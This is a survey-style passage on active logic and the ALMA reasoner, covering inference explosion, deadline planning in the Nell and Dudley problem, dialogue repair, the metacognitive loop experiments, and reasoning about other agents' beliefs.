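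An active-logic agent's tolerance of contradictions thus depends partly on which rules it lacks. Adding the missing rule would bring explosion back, even though the rule is sound both in classical logic and by the 2008 definition. Checking rules one at a time is not enough either. From P, P → Q and ¬Q, the agent may infer Q under one relabelling and Q → R under another, but no single relabelling allows both inferences.

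Every paraconsistent logic has to restrict something, so this is not a special defect of active logic. Anderson and colleagues mention an older method in which the reasoner accepts only what follows from every maximal consistent subset of its beliefs. A consistent subset is maximal if adding any of the remaining beliefs would create a contradiction. In Hovold's example, a reasoner using that method would accept neither Q nor ¬Q, whereas active consequence permits either, depending on the relabelling. The older method is more cautious, but the reasoner must first find all those subsets.

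### What the semantics leaves out

The semantics does not account for slow reasoning about the world. If a sentence about the world follows classically from consistent beliefs, it is a one-step active consequence of them, however long the proof. An agent with ordinary modus ponens needs two steps to get from P, P → Q and Q → R to R, but a rule that does it in one would be equally sound. The semantics requires a delay only for sentences about the agent itself, such as Now(t+5), which cannot follow until five steps after Now(t). An active-logic agent therefore avoids logical omniscience through the weak rules its designer gives it.

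Anderson and colleagues presented this generality as a strength because their definition sets an upper limit for many active logics. They also described an ideal agent that would reach the limit by assigning a subagent to each relabelling and testing every sentence with truth tables. They judged this agent impractical, and the tests would be impossible in full first-order logic.

The language of the 2008 paper is much narrower than that of SL7. It is essentially propositional, so it cannot express "all birds fly" as a generalisation. It also has no sentences that combine facts about the agent with facts about the world, so it cannot express the main axiom of the Brother problem ("if I did not believe B a moment ago, B is false"). The paper covers only a single agent in a world that does not change while the agent thinks. Anderson and colleagues hoped to lift these restrictions but expected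 difficulties with change, because some facts stay true for longer than others. If it is raining now, it will probably be raining in five minutes but not necessarily tomorrow, while a mountain will stay where it is for a very long time.

Mikael Asker and Jacek Malec instead expressed SL7 as a labelled deductive system, a general framework in which each formula carries a label that can affect what a reasoner may deduce from it. They then presented their own semantics in *A Semantics for Active Logic* (2006), a two-page conference paper. Anderson and colleagues thought their own version might also fit the labelled framework.

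### Too many conclusions

In SL0, the simplest step logic, an agent receives longer and longer tautologies as observations. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis reported that their program, running on an IBM PC-AT, soon had so many theorems that it slowed severely. *Active Logic and Practice* (Malec, 2009) later analysed how limited resources constrain practical active-logic reasoners.

The group's main software is ALMA, the Active Logic Machine. In *Alma/Carne* (2001), Purang presented it as a general-purpose basis for building agents and tested it on many examples of default reasoning from the literature. The Maryland group later rewrote it in C and published the code on GitHub as mclumd's *C-based Active Logic MAchine*. The user can add or delete beliefs, enter observations, and advance the reasoner one step at a time. Goldberg and Perlis describe this version, ALMA 2.0, in *Real-Time Metacognition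 and Applications*. It can also quote one sentence inside another to represent beliefs about beliefs.

The time an agent needs to check whether it holds a belief grows only in proportion to the size of its belief set, but that set can grow very fast. By 2008, the group was moving beliefs older than a fixed age out of active memory into a searchable log.

Brody, Austin and colleagues (2021), in *Using Neural Networks to Control Glut in the Active Logic Machine*, showed how little it takes to overwhelm the program. They imagined a round library with a single circular shelf, on which every book has a left and a right neighbour, and described it in three sentences:

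1. a is a book.
2. If X is a book, the left neighbour of X is a book.
3. If X is a book, the right neighbour of X is a book.

The agent would have 63 sentences of the form "… is a book" after five steps if it used only modus ponens. But ALMA also uses resolution, which can combine two generalisations into a new one, such as "if X is a book, the left neighbour of the right neighbour of X is a book". The longest chain of lefts and rights in these generalisations doubles in length at each step. There are 510 possible chains of length up to eight, and more than eight billion of length up to 32, which is the limit two steps later. Brody and colleagues estimated from their runs that the number of new conclusions after n steps grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Running five steps crashed a workstation with 384 gigabytes of memory.

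Growth on this scale also makes a step a poor unit of time, because Now(t) advances by one whether ALMA has drawn ten conclusions or ten million. Without an outside clock, an agent like Dudley could not tell how close the train was by counting steps.

### Teaching a network what to infer

Brody and colleagues proposed a version of ALMA that draws only some of the available conclusions. The program lists pairs of sentences that it might combine, and a small neural network gives each pair a priority. The program discards pairs whose priority is too low and processes a fixed number of the highest-priority pairs. It always updates the clock. In their experiments, the program made one inference per step, which they called an atomic step, whereas ordinary ALMA makes all the inferences it can in each step.

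They first trained the network to recognise pairs that cannot be combined. ALMA proposes pairs by a crude match, so it may pair a rule about f(X, 0) with the fact f(a, 1), although 0 and 1 do not match. In a test where 100 conclusions were available, the program made fewer than 50 successful inferences when it ranked the pairs at random and over 90 after training. This saves effort but does not ensure that the conclusions are relevant. An agent searching a study for a book can still draw any number of correct conclusions about the lamp.

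To address relevance, Brody and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, on the library problem. Each new sentence earned one point for every "right" it contained. After a million training runs of ten inferences each, the network had learned to apply sentence 3 to whichever book already had the most rights. In a test of 1,024 inferences, it reached a sentence with 1,024 nested rights. They said that ordinary ALMA could not have reached ten nested rights.

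The result shows that selecting inferences can keep the reasoner running when drawing all of them would not. It provides little evidence about whether a network can recognise what matters in a real task, because the experiment used a toy reward and a programmer could have written the winning strategy in one line.

A better strategy for reaching a long chain is to combine sentence 3 with itself, and then each result with itself. Ten inferences would give a generalisation with 1,024 rights, and an eleventh would apply it to book a. Brody and colleagues noted that an agent that could use the number of steps it had left could do better by building long generalisations first and applying them as late as possible. Their network could not learn to do this because its input was only the current pair of sentences, with no information about the time or the rest of the belief set. They planned to add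 the agent's state in later work.

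## Use in agents that face deadlines, conversation and their own mistakes

To meet a deadline, an agent has to fit both its thinking and its acting into the time left. *How to (Plan to) Meet a Deadline Between Now and Then* (Nirkhe, Kraus and colleagues, 1997) describes a planner built in active logic that checks at every step whether both will fit. It keeps a running estimate of the time needed to carry out the current plan's actions and to do the thinking they still require, such as breaking an action into smaller ones or deciding when it will start. The planner adds this estimate to the current time, given by Now(t). If the total is no later than the deadline, it continues with the plan. Otherwise it freezes the plan, though it may return to it later.

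In one version of the Nell and Dudley problem, Dudley is at home, 30 paces from Nell, and the train will reach her at time step 50. Each pace takes one time step. Dudley plans backwards from the rescue.

| Step | What happens to the plan | Estimate | Current time plus estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pull Nell off the tracks | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Untie her first | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | Run to the tracks before that; untying becomes three actions | 7 | 10 |
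| 4 | The run will start from home | 9 | 13 |
| 5 | The run becomes 30 paces | 38 | 43 |
| 6 | The first pace will start now | 37 | 43 |

Each estimate describes the plan as it stood one step earlier. The estimate of 9 at step 4 includes three steps for planning the run and none for running, because Dudley had not yet decided where the run would begin. Once he decides, the estimate jumps to 38. From then on the total stays at 43, since each passing step leaves one less step of work. Dudley reaches the tracks at step 36, spends that step deciding when to start untying, and has Nell out of danger at step 42.

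The estimate leaves out the time Dudley may later spend choosing between plans. Nirkhe and colleagues count this time only as it passes. This avoids the regress of planning how long to plan, but it means Dudley cannot tell in advance that a decision will be slow. They concede that the estimates will be too low if planning keeps adding tasks that consist only of thinking.

Other researchers ignored the time an agent spends reasoning about its own reasoning. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues quote one group that had reduced this time to "an insignificant level" in practice. If that is generally possible, there is little to gain from counting it. Nirkhe and colleagues replied that it is unlikely in very unfamiliar situations, where the agent has no prior idea of what is worth trying. Their example does not test this, because Dudley spends 34 of his 42 steps running, untying and pulling, which leaves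 only eight for thought.

They implemented the planner in Prolog, a programming language based on logic, and the program produced the sequence above. It also handled a variant in which Dudley may need a knife to cut the ropes. He considers picking it up before he runs or going back for it afterwards, and drops the second plan because going back would undo his run. They worked only on paper through a third case, in which he telephones the station so that the driver can stop the train. Running the program confirmed that the rules produce the intended sequence of thoughts and actions. Nirkhe and colleagues said they had not tried to build a state-of-the-art planner, and they left experiments comparing planning strategies to later work.

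### Choosing between two rescues

Nirkhe and colleagues also considered an agent that can attend to only a few beliefs at a time. They proved that an agent limited to two at a time will eventually derive everything that an agent with unlimited memory would. The proof assumes that the observations are consistent and that no rule ever withdraws a conclusion, which excludes the clock rule. Because a conclusion may come too late for an agent with a deadline, they added rules for deciding what to think about.

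If Dudley is working on both the run to the tracks and the telephone call, he gives each plan a few steps of attention in turn. When the current time plus the time estimates for both plans exceeds the deadline, he drops the plan with the larger estimate. In the original example, he gives up the run and heads for his neighbour's telephone.

Nirkhe and colleagues acknowledged that the plan with the larger estimate may just be the one the agent has worked out in more detail. This seems to be a serious problem, because in the table the estimate for the same rescue rose from 9 steps at step 4 to 38 at step 5, although the rescue had not become any harder. An agent that follows this rule could abandon a sound plan for one it has barely thought through.

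### Repairing a misunderstanding

Conversation also has deadlines, since a listener who takes fifteen seconds to reply will seem inattentive or rude. In *Modeling Time and Meta-Reasoning in Dialogue via Active Logic*, Perlis, Purang and colleagues focused more on a speaker's need to look back over the last few moments and see what went wrong. They rebuilt the dialogue manager of TRAINS-96 around ALMA. TRAINS-96 is a University of Rochester program that plans train routes with a user who types or speaks.

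Suppose two trains, A and B, are in Boston. The user asks the program to send "the Boston train" to New York, meaning B, and it sends A. The user replies, "No, send the Boston train to New York." If the reply is taken literally, the user has rejected a request and then repeated it. The original TRAINS-96 would send A again.

The version with active logic keeps a record of how it got from the user's words to its own action, and can therefore go back over them:

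1. It interpreted "the Boston train" as "the train in Boston".
2. It took this to be train A, and sent A to New York.
3. The user's "no" conflicts with the assumption that this was the right response.
4. The new request is the same as the old one, so the user has probably not had a change of mind. The program may have picked the wrong train.
5. It looks for another train in Boston and sends B. If there were no other, it would ask the user for the train's name.

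In 1999 Perlis and colleagues had only sketched this solution and planned to implement it. *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (Anderson and Perlis, 2005) reported that it was working and that the program had handled this exchange in a test. The paper gave no success rate over a larger set of conversations, so the example shows that the record of past reasoning is useful, but not how often the program would find the right explanation for a "no".

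A later program, ALFRED, could ask about words it did not know. If the user told it to send "the Metro" to Boston, it asked what "Metro" meant. Once it learned that this was another word for Metroliner, one of the trains, it carried out the request. If the user did not answer a question in the expected time, ALFRED repeated it, then asked whether everything was all right, and finally stopped expecting an answer.

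To do this, an agent must distinguish a word from the thing it refers to. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues give an example in which this distinction matters even more. Sally is talking about someone whom the agent takes to be its friend John. She mentions his broken leg and his wife, but the agent believes that John is unmarried, so it records a contradiction. Sally then explains that she means another man called John. The agent now attributes the broken leg and the wife to "the person I first took to be John", and creates a separate expression for each man. It notices the contradiction by itself, but it needs Sally to tell it that the cause is mistaken identity.

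### The metacognitive loop

Anderson and Perlis generalised these repairs into what they called the metacognitive loop, in which a system notes that something is wrong, assesses the problem, and guides a response into place. They wanted to reduce brittleness, the tendency of programs to fail completely when conditions differ even slightly from what their designers planned for. One of their examples is a vehicle in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles, that kept trying to drive through a fence it could not see. If it had checked whether it was moving forward as expected, it could at least have noticed that it was stuck.

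Active logic can turn a disappointed expectation into a direct contradiction. Anderson and Perlis imagine someone waiting in a restaurant for a friend due at noon, with one step per minute to keep the example readable:

- **12:00:** The agent does not see its friend. It has an expectation that it will see the friend at 12:00, and a rule for turning expectations into beliefs when they fall due.
- **12:01:** The rule tells the agent to add "I see my friend" to its beliefs.
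- **12:02:** The agent believes both "I see my friend" and "I do not see my friend".
- **12:03:** It records the contradiction.

The agent now looks for this kind of problem in a stored list. It finds "missed appointment" and takes the first response listed, which is to phone the friend. If nothing in the list matches, it can ask for help, experiment, postpone the task or give up. A lack of progress also counts as a problem, so an agent that gets stuck on a repair will eventually notice.

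It is odd for the agent to believe, even briefly, that it can see someone who isn't there, and in classical logic this would be disastrous. In active logic, it gives the agent a uniform way to detect many kinds of failure. Deciding what to expect and how to respond is harder. Anderson and Perlis listed both as open research questions, along with how to assess a problem accurately. In 2011 Cox, Oates and Perlis judged that neither the metacognitive loop nor Meta-AQUA, another system that learns from failed expectations, accounted for the full variety of known metacognitive phenomena.

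The main experiment used reinforcement learning in a simulated eight-by-eight grid with rewards in two opposite corners. A learner took 10,000 actions, enough to develop a good but not optimal policy (a rule for what to do in each square). Then the experimenters abruptly changed the values of the rewards. They compared three standard learning methods, Q-learning, SARSA and prioritized sweeping, with and without a metacognitive loop.

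The simpler loop tracked the average reward per turn, the time between rewards and the reward in each square. After three violated expectations, it discarded the policy and restarted the learner. The more sophisticated version could also ignore a problem or make a small adjustment. For instance, if rewards began to take longer to reach, it first treated this as a sign that the learner was going round in circles and made the learner explore more. It restarted the learner only if more exploration failed or if the rewards had clearly changed.

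The measure was performance after the change. The standard learners did worse after larger changes. The simple loop beat them when the change was large, and the sophisticated loop did best overall, despite some weakness after mid-sized changes. Anderson and Perlis graphed the results for Q-learning but stated no scores, so their text supports a ranking better than any particular size of improvement. They found the time between rewards much more informative than the average reward per turn. Anderson, Oates and colleagues published the reinforcement learning work separately in *The metacognitive loop I* (2006).

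In another project, a neural network learned to steer an agent while a monitor recorded collisions and their circumstances. The monitor could restart the network with different weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or retrain it on particular inputs. Anderson and Perlis reported that the agent behaved better during training and learned to navigate faster, but they again gave no figures.

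These results are evidence that self-monitoring helps, but they are little evidence that active logic does. The dialogue systems did use active logic. Anderson and Perlis said that most of their studies of this kind used it, but did not say whether the reinforcement learner or the navigator was among them. Neither system, as they described it, requires active logic. An ordinary program can count three violated expectations and restart a learner, and the standard learners in the comparison had no monitor at all. To show that the logic itself helps, an experiment would have to compare two systems with the same expectations and responses, only one of which reasoned about them in active logic.

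### Quoting beliefs

An agent that reasons about its own mistakes, or about what someone else has understood, needs beliefs about beliefs. These are awkward to express in the usual language of first-order logic. That language can express "Carol likes Bob", because "Carol" and "Bob" are names, but "Bob likes cake" is a sentence and cannot take the place of a name. *Time-Situated Metacognitive Agency and Other Aspects of Commonsense Reasoning* (Goldberg, 2022) extends active logic with quotation, which turns a sentence into a name for that sentence. The agent can then believe that Carol believes "Bob likes cake", or that Bob believes "Carol believes 'Bob likes cake'".

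Quoted variables require more care, as in the default "if X is a bird and I do not believe 'X does not fly', then X flies". Under Goldberg's conventions, a variable inside quotation marks normally stands for everything, so the quoted sentence would mean "nothing flies". When applying the rule to Tweety, the agent would check whether it believed that nothing flies, find that it did not, and conclude that Tweety flies. Goldberg therefore added a mark that connects a quoted variable to the same variable outside the quotation, so that the agent checks for "Tweety does not fly" instead.

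Goldberg and Perlis used this notation to make an agent correct a rule that was too strict. The agent, Alma, starts by believing that all mollusks have shells, that all cephalopods are mollusks, and that no cephalopods have shells. It then observes that Steve is a cephalopod.

1. By step 3, Alma has concluded that Steve has a shell, because he is a mollusk, and that he has none, because he is a cephalopod. It distrusts both conclusions.
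2. It traces them to their premises and finds that cephalopods are an exception to the rule about mollusks. It replaces that rule with a default: a mollusk has a shell unless Alma currently believes that it is abnormal in this respect.
3. At step 5, Alma again holds both conclusions about Steve, and at step 6 it detects the contradiction.
4. By step 8, it has reinstated the belief that Steve has no shell, because that belief comes from the narrower category.

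Goldberg and Perlis also had Alma check at each step whether it believed that Steve had a shell. For step 3 the answer was no, because of the contradiction. For step 5 the answer was both yes and no, and for step 8 it was no, because Alma now believed that he did not.

This is an advance on SL7, which had no general reason to prefer one side of a contradiction. The preference for narrower categories supplies one, and Alma also repairs the rule that caused the contradiction. But the method depends on treating the observation of Steve as certain, and on one category lying inside the other. In the Nixon diamond, neither Quakers nor Republicans are a subgroup of the other. Goldberg and Perlis list a case of overlapping categories among their solutions, but they write in their conclusion that the method does not extend to such cases.

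### A birthday surprise

The other main example comes from Ernest Davis, a researcher in commonsense reasoning. Alma tells Bob that it has decided to give Carol a cake for her birthday. Whether the cake will be a surprise depends on whether Carol is close enough to overhear, and on what everyone concludes from this.

Alma reserves part of its belief set for each of the other agents. It puts what it thinks Carol believes in Carol's part and applies its own inference rules there, one step at a time. Bob's part contains a smaller part for what Bob thinks Carol believes.

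Suppose that all three are standing together and that this is common knowledge. Alma at first assumes that Carol has not heard, because it has not yet worked out that she is nearby. It then concludes that she has heard, notices the contradiction and resolves it. The main conclusions arrive in this order:

- **Step 8:** Alma believes that Carol will not be surprised.
- **Step 12:** Alma believes that Carol believes this too.
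- **Step 14:** Alma believes that Bob believes that Carol believes it.

If Alma knows only that Bob is nearby, it assumes that Carol has not overheard and will be surprised. In a third version, Alma and Carol know that Carol is within earshot, but Bob does not. Alma then expects Carol not to be surprised, but it cannot derive that conclusion when it models Bob's reasoning.

An agent that reasons this way can avoid the mistake of the two agents in the 1986 paper, who each assumed the other had already derived C. It can recognize that Bob is able to derive a conclusion that is not yet in his part of the belief set.

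Goldberg and Perlis ran these examples in ALMA 2.0 with axioms they wrote for the purpose. The agents believe whatever they hear, and the axioms specify what is common knowledge. The model gives Bob and Carol the same inference rules as Alma. The step numbers mark when Alma reaches its conclusions about them, but they might reach their own at different times, and Carol could overhear every word and still be surprised by the cake if she were distracted.
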